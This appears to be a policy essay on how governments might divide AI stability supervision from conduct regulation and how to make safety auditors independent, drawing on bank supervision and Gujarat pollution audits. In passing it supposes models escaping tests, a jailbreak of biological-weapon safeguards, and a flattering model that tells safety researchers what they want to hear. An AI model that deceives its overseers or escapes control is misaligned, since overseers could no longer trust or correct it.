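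Turner's evidence bears more directly on twin peaks. *The Turner Review* concluded that, with hindsight, the FSA's work on banks had been "biased" towards conduct. Turner thought conduct was especially likely to draw attention away from stability in good economic times, when a crash seems remote. He had joined the FSA only the previous September, so he had little reason to defend its record, though he did have a reason to oppose splitting the agency.

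He also gave other explanations. The FSA's leaders had believed that markets mostly correct themselves and that a bank's managers understand its risks better than officials do. When supervisors did work on banks' soundness, they spent most of their effort on a new set of international capital rules and too little on trading risks and on whether banks could keep paying their debts. Yet the same agency greatly improved its supervision of insurers' finances between 2002 and 2004. If combining the two aims were enough to make a regulator neglect stability, that supervision should have suffered too.

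The FSA's legal duties may have mattered too. Parliament had given it four objectives: market confidence, public understanding of finance, consumer protection and fighting financial crime. Only market confidence comes close to stability. A single agency with an explicit duty to keep banks sound might have divided its time differently.

Turner would have kept the FSA and protected its stability work within it. The government that took office in 2010 split it instead. The *Financial Services Act 2012* renamed the FSA the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which kept responsibility for conduct and for the finances of smaller companies. In April 2013 a new Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), under the Bank of England, took over supervising the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms.

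### Australia keeps its two agencies

In Australia, ASIC regulates conduct, while the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. Having a separate conduct regulator didn't prevent the misconduct that Hayne's inquiry uncovered. According to the legal journal LSJ, Hayne held the companies primarily responsible, but also blamed APRA and ASIC for failing to enforce the law effectively.

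In the *Final Report* (2019) of the Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry, Hayne nonetheless recommended keeping twin peaks. According to Crikey (2019), he rejected a proposal to give some of ASIC's work to the competition regulator, because the move would disrupt enforcement and the work would be demanding whichever agency did it. He cited the Treasury's view that a broad remit isn't a problem for an agency with strong leaders and enough staff. ASIC probably didn't have enough staff. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2019) found that its funding had more than tripled since 1995 but its staff had grown by only 18%, while the number of registered companies had risen from under 1 million to over 2.6 million.

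Several of Hayne's recommendations dealt with the gap between the two agencies. Although APRA and ASIC had worked side by side for two decades, he wanted the law to make them cooperate, share as much information as practicable, and tell each other whenever either suspected a breach that the other could punish. iTnews' *Royal Commission demands central enforcement database for ASIC, APRA* describes his plan for a shared database, updated almost in real time, from which the agencies would withhold records only as an exception. He also proposed a new authority, independent of the government, to assess both agencies at least every two years.

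Hayne also gave APRA some work that looks like conduct regulation. He asked it to examine whether companies' pay and culture encouraged misconduct, and wanted the two agencies to jointly administer the rules on senior bankers' accountability. This is sensible, because managers who let staff cheat customers may also let them hide losses. But it means twin peaks avoids less duplication than a clean split between stability and conduct would.

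A Senate committee has since urged the government to consider splitting ASIC into a companies regulator and a financial conduct authority. The committee wrote in the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations* that ASIC had "comprehensively failed". Professional Planner reported that Hayne had left open a different option, creating a specialist civil enforcement body if the agencies didn't improve. Such a body would separate prosecutors from examiners across the whole industry.

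### What the cases show about cause

Britain's single regulator failed on stability, but Australia had a dedicated conduct regulator and still had failures of conduct. Nor does the British failure prove that twin peaks is better for stability. The Netherlands adopted twin peaks in 2002, and in 2008 its government had to nationalise the Dutch parts of the bank Fortis and put €10 billion into another bank, ING. Australia's large banks survived the same crisis, but a mining boom and a government guarantee of their deposits helped them.

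Turner saw no correlation between a country's regulatory structure and how well it had coped with the crisis. His two examples of relative success, Canada and Spain, organised their supervision differently. Three years later Spain needed European loans to rescue its banks, so such comparisons depend heavily on their timing. Britain's largest banks have stayed open since 2013, but regulators also made them hold much more capital after the crisis, and nobody can say how much the split contributed.

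The cases do support the narrower claim that an agency with two aims can neglect the one that seems less urgent. Turner described this happening, understandably, because customers complain every day and banks seldom collapse. A proper test would need records of how officials spent their time before and after several agencies merged or split. *The Road From “Twin Peaks”* (Taylor, 2009) concluded that some version of twin peaks would probably suit the United States better than a single regulator, but this was an informed judgement about design and not a measured effect.

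### Dividing up the risks from AI

For a frontier developer, stability would cover the theft of model weights, models that escape human control, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. It would also cover the disorderly failure of the company itself. If a large developer went bankrupt overnight, hospitals and banks might lose a model they depended on, security staff would leave, and creditors might want to sell the weights to the highest bidder. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a similar point when the American government's order forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, comparing reliance on a few AI models with the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis (The Next Web, *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

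Conduct regulation would cover deceiving customers or investors, harming consumers, endangering children and infringing copyright. Most of these problems also arise outside frontier developers. A small company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model can harm a child, so a conduct agency needs to watch thousands of businesses. A stability supervisor would oversee five to ten developers and would need to know each of them very well. It would also need staff cleared to read classified reports on weapons and foreign spies, while a conduct agency's lawyers can handle misleading subscriptions without security clearances.

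These differences favour separate agencies more strongly than the record of bank failures does. In the United States, the FTC and state attorneys general also handle conduct already, so legislators could separate the two functions just by creating a stability supervisor.

Separate regulators would mainly lose the connections between the two kinds of evidence. A model that flatters its users may encourage a vulnerable teenager's worst ideas, and the same tendency might lead it to tell safety researchers what they want to hear. Families would complain to the conduct agency, but the supervisor might be the only body able to recognise a wider fault in how the company trains its models. Agencies that told each other only about suspected breaches of law would miss this, because nobody may have broken a rule.

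### A false statement about a safety test

Suppose outside experts try to make a developer's new model help with a biological weapon, and one team succeeds. The developer repairs the safeguard but never repeats the test. It announces that the experts failed and leaves the team's result out of its public report. Three weeks after the model's release, the stability supervisor receives the team's findings.

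The supervisor should act first, because people are using the model and the repair may not work. It can ask the team to repeat the attack that day and, if the attack succeeds, order the company to block the relevant requests. A lawsuit over the false statement can wait a few weeks with little harm. Once a conduct agency opens an investigation, the company's lawyers will also want to approve every answer its engineers give, which would slow the repair.

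However, the supervisor should tell the conduct agency within days. Otherwise, officials embarrassed at having missed the lie might prefer to settle privately, and the company would have more time to lose or destroy its records. The team's findings and the company's announcement would make up much of the case. The supervisor could remove the exact instructions that defeated the safeguard, since they would be dangerous in a court file and a judge could probably decide without them whether the company lied. The conduct agency would then demand internal emails to find out who knew about the test. If an email mentioned another failed test, the agency should tell the supervisor immediately.

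The two agencies' orders could still conflict. The conduct agency may want the company to correct its statement at once, while the supervisor wants it to wait until the safeguard is fixed, because a correction would tell attackers that the safeguard can be bypassed. Or the conduct agency may ask a court to stop sales of the model when the supervisor knows that hospitals use it and need a month to switch.

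Britain has a procedure for disputes like these. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000), the FCA and PRA must consult each other before doing anything that may seriously set back the other's objectives. They must publish a memorandum on how they work together and review it every year. Better Regulation reproduces a further duty to consult before issuing certain disciplinary notices.

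If they still disagree, the PRA can order the FCA not to use a power against a company the PRA supervises, or not to use it in a particular way, under the section of the Act headed *Power of PRA to require FCA to refrain from specified action*. To do so, the PRA must believe that the FCA's plan may threaten the financial system, cause a company to fail in a damaging way, or interrupt core services, and that the order is necessary to avoid this. The FCA has no matching power over the PRA.

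An AI supervisor with this power could postpone the correction until the repair worked, or delay the sales ban until the hospitals had switched. But the power would need tighter limits than in Britain, where an order can last until the PRA revokes it. A supervisor could use an open-ended order to hide its own mistake. If the order expired after 30 days unless a judge renewed it, customers would normally learn the truth within about a month. The supervisor also shouldn't be able to cancel a fine for lying, except perhaps where paying it would bring down the company.

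The British Act also lets the Treasury decide which agency is responsible for a disputed subject, normally with Parliament's approval beforehand. In an emergency the Treasury can decide immediately, but Parliament must approve the decision within 28 days. A similar provision would be useful for AI because some problems won't fit a list of responsibilities that legislators write today, and it would be quicker than passing a new statute each time.

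### How governments divide the work now

Few governments have drawn the line between stability and conduct deliberately. The division usually follows from which office already existed.

| Government | Who receives safety information | Who can penalise a company that misled the public about safety |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Office | Mostly national consumer authorities; the Commission can fine a company that misled the Office |
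| California | The Office of Emergency Services | The Attorney General |
| New York, from January 2027 | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | The Attorney General |
| United States, federal | CAISI, mostly through voluntary cooperation | The FTC |

The AI Office has the most mixed duties of these bodies. It has about 35 people on the work, so time spent on copyright leaves less for model security. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against putting all its effort into cybersecurity and loss of control, and said it shouldn't base its priorities on headlines. She can now make that case as one of two co-chairs of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which elected her in November, according to Uuk.

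She fears that stability will crowd out conduct, the opposite of what happened at the FSA during a long calm. The AI Office got its powers in a summer when models were escaping from tests. Putting loss of control first is probably right for now, because the possible harm is much greater and national authorities can deal with many of the harms to consumers. But only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's copyright duties on model developers. Turner's remedy of protecting the neglected aim inside the agency would fit here. After Northern Rock, the FSA set a minimum number of supervisors for each of its most important companies, and the Commission could likewise reserve a few posts for copyright.

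The AI Office also works on AI innovation, according to Uuk, so the EU hasn't fully separated safety from promotion either.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services reads reports and the Attorney General sues. This resembles a separation of examiners from prosecutors, except that the Office of Emergency Services can't examine anyone. The Attorney General handles both safety violations under SB 53 and ordinary consumer cases, so one office pursues both aims.

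### New York's RAISE Act

New York's original bill would have given more of this work to the Attorney General. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the bill would have given her access to developers' unredacted safety protocols. The final version sends developers' reports to DIGIT instead, to bring the law closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley.

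The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets DIGIT write rules and add reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. DIGIT's role could therefore expand more than that of California's office. Its parent department already supervises banks and insurers, so it could borrow staff who know how to examine a company. But the Act doesn't expressly empower DIGIT to inspect a developer, order a better safeguard or delay a release.

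DIGIT's penalties are small and concern only registration. A large developer must file a statement with its addresses, main owners and contacts before it can develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years. If it doesn't file, or leaves false information in the statement, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing. A full year of fines comes to $365,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue over more serious violations, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk.

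The weak point is how the two offices share information. DIGIT must consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General, but can decide not to. In the biological weapons example, DIGIT might have a confidential summary that contradicted the developer's announcement, while the Attorney General had seen only the announcement. Hayne's rule that each agency must report suspected breaches to the other would close this gap, and DIGIT could adopt it as a policy before the Act takes effect. If the rule covered only suspected breaches, developers could still admit to ordinary weaknesses without expecting a lawsuit.

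### CAISI and the Commerce Department

The federal body closest to a stability supervisor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models but cannot regulate developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body inside the Commerce Department. The FTC handles deception, so the federal government has separated stability from conduct. However, it has put the safety testers in a department that traditionally promotes American industry.

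*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) proposes splitting CAISI. The staff who test models before release and coordinate with other agencies would become the core of a new supervisor, still within the Commerce Department but outside NIST. NIST would keep the work on standards, international coordination and the capabilities of foreign adversaries. Moving supervision out of NIST would protect its reputation as a neutral standards body, but the new supervisor and the officials who promote American AI would still answer to the same cabinet secretary.

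Thomas acknowledges that the Commerce Department leans towards industry, but thinks the choice of department matters less than it used to. Since the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, any supervisor will tend to follow the party in power. Thomas also considers the alternatives worse. A new agency would have the cleanest start but could take years to set up, the Energy Department has no tradition of regulating, and the Treasury lacks technical expertise.

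This argument is only partly convincing. A president can't personally decide how seriously to take each failed test, and a commerce secretary will hear from companies about lost sales more often than from anyone about biological weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission's critics worried about this kind of daily pressure, which doesn't depend on who is president.

On the other hand, the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 in June, so a department that promotes industry isn't always lenient. The episode suggests a different danger, which is that officials who also negotiate trade, control exports and help companies sell abroad could use a safety decision to win something unrelated. A developer that received an order from them would struggle to tell whether its model was the real reason.

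Congress hasn't settled any of this. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in November that several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports and tests before release, but that none had become law.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board to coordinate AI stability between countries, and the open letter that Stuart Russell and others sent to EU leaders in the autumn asked them to support it, according to Uuk. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators have worked together since 2009. Carney used to chair that board. In June, he compared it with a forum Sam Altman had suggested for setting AI standards, according to an OpenAI executive quoted by The Logic.

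The Financial Stability Board agrees on standards, watches for shared risks and reviews whether its members have done what they promised, but it can't give orders to a bank or a government. A similar AI board could circulate warnings about stolen weights or escaped models and leave copyright and consumer protection to each country. That division seems reasonable, because a model that escapes in California can attack a company in France within minutes, whereas countries can have different copyright laws without endangering each other. But a board without binding powers couldn't have given the EU access to Mythos in June, when the American export order blocked it.

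## Who carries out the examinations

Whichever agency is responsible for AI safety, examiners have to read the developer's logs, question its engineers and rerun its tests. They could work for the government, for a self-regulatory organisation (an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's oversight) or for a private firm. The firm might be a government-accredited verifier or just an auditor that the developer hires.

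Under each arrangement, a different party has the power to choose, pay and replace the examiner. In the table, the self-regulatory column follows Thomas's design. The accredited-verifier column follows the final phase of *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. The last column follows a new Illinois law.

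| | Government staff | Self-regulatory organisation | Accredited verifiers | Hired auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the examiner | The agency | The organisation | The developer chooses one, the government assigns another | The developer |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The industry, through a levy on computing | Developers, through a fund the regulator runs | The developer |
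| Who directs the work | The agency | The organisation's board | The regulator | The auditor, within the terms of the law |
| Who can dismiss the examiner | The agency | The organisation | The regulator, by withdrawing accreditation | The developer, by hiring someone else next year |
| Who sees the report | The agency | The organisation, whose own work a government agency can examine | The regulator | The developer in full, the state and the public with redactions |
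| Who can punish the developer | The agency, or a court | The organisation, or its supervising agency for major violations | The government alone | A court, if the Attorney General sues |

### When the polluter hires the auditor

Companies in most industries hire their own auditors, who know they may lose the client if their report is harsh. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, the Indian state where they also ran their experiment on inspections.

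Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could decertify them for false reports, and an audit firm couldn't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

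The experiment covered 473 plants. About half continued as before. For the others, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. Auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

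Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

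Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, randomly assigned auditors could still take bribes if nobody rechecked their work, and auditors whose work was rechecked would still want a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned at random.

An AI regulator could copy most of this. Rechecking might even be easier, because a developer can preserve the exact version of a model that the auditor tested, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Paying auditors for accuracy would be riskier. The auditors and engineers in Gujarat used the same standard procedures, but nobody has a standard procedure for finding out whether a model is deceptive. An auditor who discovered a real danger that the rechecking team missed would look inaccurate and lose money.

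The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for the worst polluters. An AI developer, by contrast, might not install a safeguard that meant giving up $300 million if an honest audit could lead only to a $1 million fine.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as skipping the audit, and up to $3 million for each later one.

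The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids the developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Those limits are understandable, but they could leave very little evidence for anyone who later wanted to recheck the auditor's work.

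In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, and assess the developer's internal controls. That section also covers release reports and misleading statements about safety, but the audit doesn't cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section. A bigger limitation is that the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate, so a developer that promises little and keeps those promises can pass.

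The developer then decides what to redact, for reasons the law allows, and sends the redacted report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), no state body has an explicit right to the full version. An official who suspected that a redaction hid a failed test rather than a trade secret might have to sue to see the missing text.

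This makes Illinois's system closer to Gujarat's old one than to its new one. The ban on result-based fees helps, but a developer can still drop a strict auditor after a year, and the Act doesn't provide for rechecks. Leniency is more likely to show up in judgement calls, such as whether a missed test was a "material" deviation. I wouldn't expect auditors to invent readings, because the developers can easily afford a proper audit, the lead auditor has to sign the report, and a large accounting firm has a reputation to protect.

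Illinois could fix much of this without starting again. The emergency agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act. Legislators could also let it collect audit fees in a central pool and assign auditors at random, as Gujarat did. But random assignment requires several qualified firms, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the statute doesn't settle who will do the audits.

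### California regulates the auditors

California will regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Under AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state's Government Operations Agency from 2029, according to Mondaq. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for what the audit covers. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

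The second law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the agency that they have expertise in AI risk. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, says they must also be independent of the companies they assess. A developer might hire one partly to protect itself in court, because the law makes such an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from a model. In April 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) described an earlier version that would have let verifiers grant developers some protection from liability.

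Registration should keep out the least competent auditors, and the rule on former employees is sensible. But California still has developers choose and pay their own auditors, as clients did in Gujarat, where auditors filed false reports even though the regulator had certified them.

Newsom went further on 18 September with an executive order that speeds up both laws. He told the agency to recommend by 16 November whether to place verifiers inside frontier companies to check safety frameworks and risk assessments. He also asked for advice on a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government could verify. A verifier on the premises could see a failed test in the week it happened, which an annual auditor can't. But a verifier who works there every day, and whose employer depends on the company's fees, would be under more pressure than a visiting auditor. If California adopts the idea,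 the state should choose the verifiers and control their pay.

Other legislators are considering similar systems. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the verifiers that developers hire. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has obtained promises of outside audits without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with one page of commitments (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

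Each company agreed to four layers of protection. It will run internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

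The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and, in White House wording quoted by CNA (2026), "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

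An internal team and a board committee are useful because they give a worried engineer somebody to tell, and the committee can't easily claim later that it didn't know. They also do some of the work that bank supervisors expect of a bank's own risk managers and directors. If all six companies keep their promises, they will have more outside scrutiny in 2027 than Illinois could legally require before 2028.

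But the Accord doesn't give the government a supervisor's powers. No official can use it to demand a test result, attend a meeting or read the auditor's report, which goes to the board committee. If the committee decides to release a model over the auditor's objections, nobody can use the Accord to delay the release or fine the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement also has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

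This arrangement is weaker than Gujarat's old system of hired auditors, who at least sent their reports to a regulator that could close the plant. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the freedom to choose an unlicensed auditor a strength because it avoids the problems of government licensing. But it criticizes the Accord for not saying who decides whether a company's controls are good enough, whether a clean audit protects the company from legal action, or what happens to a new developer that never signed.

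The FTC might treat a broken promise as deception. A promise to hire an auditor by a fixed date is specific enough for that, but a promise to aim for a meeting is very hard to break. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. He will know what the companies promised, but his dual role may also make them less frank with the task force.

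### Government examiners first, verifiers later

American officials test some models themselves, but only when the developer agrees. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or approval. The government chooses and pays these examiners, so they don't depend on developers for work.

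ARI would make government examination compulsory from the start. Its plan covers companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A team modelled on the Federal Reserve's bank supervisors would examine each developer's practices, and other officials would test its models. Both are necessary because a company might not respond when a test shows that its model has crossed a danger threshold, and an examination might find that the company never ran the test.

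The examiners would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. ARI would eventually let private verifiers help with the first question, but only officials could decide the second. Illinois's auditors will have to check only whether developers follow their frameworks, so checking the frameworks against minimum standards would close the largest gap in that state's law.

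Verifiers would come in gradually, for one type of risk at a time, as the government certified that enough competent firms existed:

- In the first phase, officials carry out every examination.
- In the second, both officials and an accredited verifier of the developer's choice examine each type of risk.
- In the third, two verifiers examine it, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government.

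ARI wants officials to carry out some examinations themselves even in the third phase, partly to keep their skills current and partly so that they can reproduce the verifiers' work. Any marked difference between two examinations would trigger a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

This is the AI proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. The government assigns one of the verifiers, payment passes through a fund that the regulator runs, and officials can recheck the results. But the developer still picks the other verifier, so that verifier has the usual reason to be lenient, although the second report makes leniency easier to spot. The plan also doesn't set the fee. If a developer can negotiate the fee before paying it through the fund, the fund will do little to make the verifier independent.

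ARI would also rotate examiners, restrict moves between verifiers and developers, and cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. The cap might be awkward in such a small industry, since the country may have only five to ten frontier developers. At 20%, a verifier with no other business would need at least five of them as clients, and would then hold the secrets of at least half the industry. ARI says it would adjust the cap to the size of the market, but a higher cap would give less protection.

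The volume of work is another difficulty. ARI lists five types of risk: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control. Examining ten developers twice for each risk would take a hundred examinations per cycle. ARI expects this volume, rather than a lack of skill, to be the main reason for bringing in private firms, but admits that a healthy market for them may never appear. Its plan would still work without one if the government could hire enough people.

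Only the government could punish a developer. In an emergency, senior officials could halt training, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Under this rule, officials would have had to justify the Fable 5 order to a judge within three days or let it expire. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits. The verifiers might have some protection while officials examined the same risks, but would lose it once the public depended mainly on the verifiers' work.

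### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Membership is compulsory, and industry fees fund its budget of about $1.3 billion a year. FINRA examines its members and can fine, suspend or permanently ban them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, decides whether to approve its major rule changes and hears appeals against its decisions.

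Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026, and the idea spread quickly. According to Thomas's July article, Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body with federal supervision. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would answer to the SEC. Google's enthusiasm is a little worrying, since such a body would examine Google itself, but the company may prefer predictable rules to another surprise like the Fable 5 order.

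Under Thomas's design, a model would have to pass a set of safety tests before the developer could release it or use it internally. The organisation's staff would also audit how the developer chose its data, trained the model and monitored it afterwards. When they found a likely violation, they would first try to agree on a fix with the developer. If that failed, the organisation would hold a formal hearing, and the developer could appeal to the organisation's board, then to the supervising agency, and finally to a federal court. The organisation would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests, and leave large fines and suspensions to the agency.

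The agency could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write one itself if the organisation's version was inadequate. The organisation would need the agency's approval for its budget and every rule, and the agency could punish it for failing to enforce those rules. Courts would probably require some of these controls anyway, because the Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private body.

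These examiners would do well on the first two parts of the Gujarat test, since the organisation would assign them and pay their salaries whatever they reported. It is less certain that their work would be rechecked. The agency could examine the organisation's work, but Thomas expects it to have a limited budget and to concentrate on major violations, so it might learn that an examiner had been too lenient only after something went wrong.

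In the 1990s, a scandal over how dealers quoted share prices led the SEC to require more varied boards at FINRA's predecessor, with seats reserved for the public. Bernard Madoff's investment fraud later prompted FINRA to set up an office for whistleblowers. Thomas sees these reforms as lessons that an AI body could adopt from the start. But the reforms came only after the damage was done, and AI regulators may not be able to wait that long.

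### Who can hire the experts

Thomas's main practical argument for a private body is that it could pay enough to hire good AI engineers, who cost roughly $1 million a year each. Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, give an ordinary agency the freedom to pay market salaries, along with industry funding and faster procedures. But Congress has never given a direct regulator all three, though it has repeatedly created self-regulatory organisations that have them.

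This argument is strong, given that the EU's AI Office struggles to hire on fixed pay scales. But it is based on what Congress usually does, and ARI has found a possible way around it, which is to house the examiners in a body with the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. An agency can also hire outside engineers on contract, for example to attack a model's safeguards, and have its own staff decide what the results mean for the release. Examiners could answer many of their other questions, such as whether the board saw a failed test, without a $1 million engineer.

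Money shouldn't be the obstacle. Annual salaries of $1 million for each of 20 examiners at ten developers would total $200 million, less than a sixth of FINRA's annual budget. Thomas would raise the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits fixed in law. If those companies sold $200 billion of computing power a year, a levy of 0.1% would cover the salaries.

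A levy like this would spread the cost over everyone who uses computing, including foreign developers who rent it in the United States. It would also give each frontier developer less financial leverage than fees divided among a handful of companies, as in Illinois. Some leverage would remain, because some of the largest sellers of computing, including Google and Amazon, also develop AI models. The lower limit matters most here, since it would stop the industry from underfunding an examiner it disliked.

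The need for security clearances slightly favours government examiners over private ones. Thomas notes that foreign nationals can't get the clearances needed to test whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and uses this as a reason to keep foreign companies out of the organisation. The same restriction would also rule out many talented engineers as examiners. A private body's staff would need the same clearances, and because the government would decide who got them, officials could gain an informal veto over the body's hiring.

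The more serious worry about a private body is that the industry would control it. Thomas tries to prevent this with a board on which independent members outnumber industry members by two or three. Developers would elect the industry members together, whereas the April proposal gave each company its own seat. The president couldn't dismiss any board member, a protection against political pressure that no ordinary federal agency could be sure of having after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

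Under Thomas's rules, an independent candidate needs majority support from both the industry and the independent members. On a board like FINRA's, with 12 public members and 10 from industry, five industry members could block anyone they thought too strict. Thomas wants independent members whom the industry respects, but developers could easily judge candidates by how sympathetic they are to the industry instead. It would be safer to let the industry comment on candidates and leave the vote to the independent members.

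Thomas also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. That seems plausible when one company is skipping a precaution that the others take. It is much less plausible when they all have the same weakness, such as poor monitoring of AI agents that do internal research, because every company would have to pay to fix it. FINRA has thousands of members with different interests, while an AI body might have a dozen members with mostly the same interests.

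There is therefore a stronger case for hiring examiners outside government than for letting outsiders make the decisions. If Congress did create a self-regulatory organisation, the supervising agency would need enough engineers of its own to repeat some of the tests. With only ten developers, rechecking one test in five, as in Gujarat, would be manageable.

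## How to oversee developers with short records

Examiners, whoever employs them, will have little history to judge a developer by. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, and some of the practices that would most worry a supervisor, such as letting AI agents do much of a company's research, are newer than that.

Regulators of older industries, such as banking, can learn from a long record. With enough banks and enough years, they can count failures and see which kinds of bank fail most often. They also learn what an ordinary month looks like, so they notice when deposits move unusually fast. And once a bank has been through two recessions, they know whether its directors admit losses early or hide them. An AI developer that has had only rapid growth and eager investors hasn't yet shown how its managers behave under pressure.

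### What three quiet years prove

It is tempting to treat the absence of a catastrophe so far as a sign that developers are careful. It is some evidence, but a short calculation shows how weak it is. Suppose that in any month a developer has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that each month is independent of the others. The chance of n months in a row without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that the record leaves open at 95% confidence, we look for the value that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

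(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Suppose five developers have each operated for three years without a catastrophe, for a total of 180 developer-months. By the rule of three, the upper limit on each developer's risk, at 95% confidence, is 3/180, or about 1.7% a month and 18% a year. At that limit, the chance that at least one of the five would cause a catastrophe in the next year is 63%. The true risk could be a thousand times smaller, but a regulator can't tell from the record alone.

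| Record without a catastrophe | Highest yearly risk per developer that it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Five developers for six months | 70% |
| Five developers for three years | 18% |
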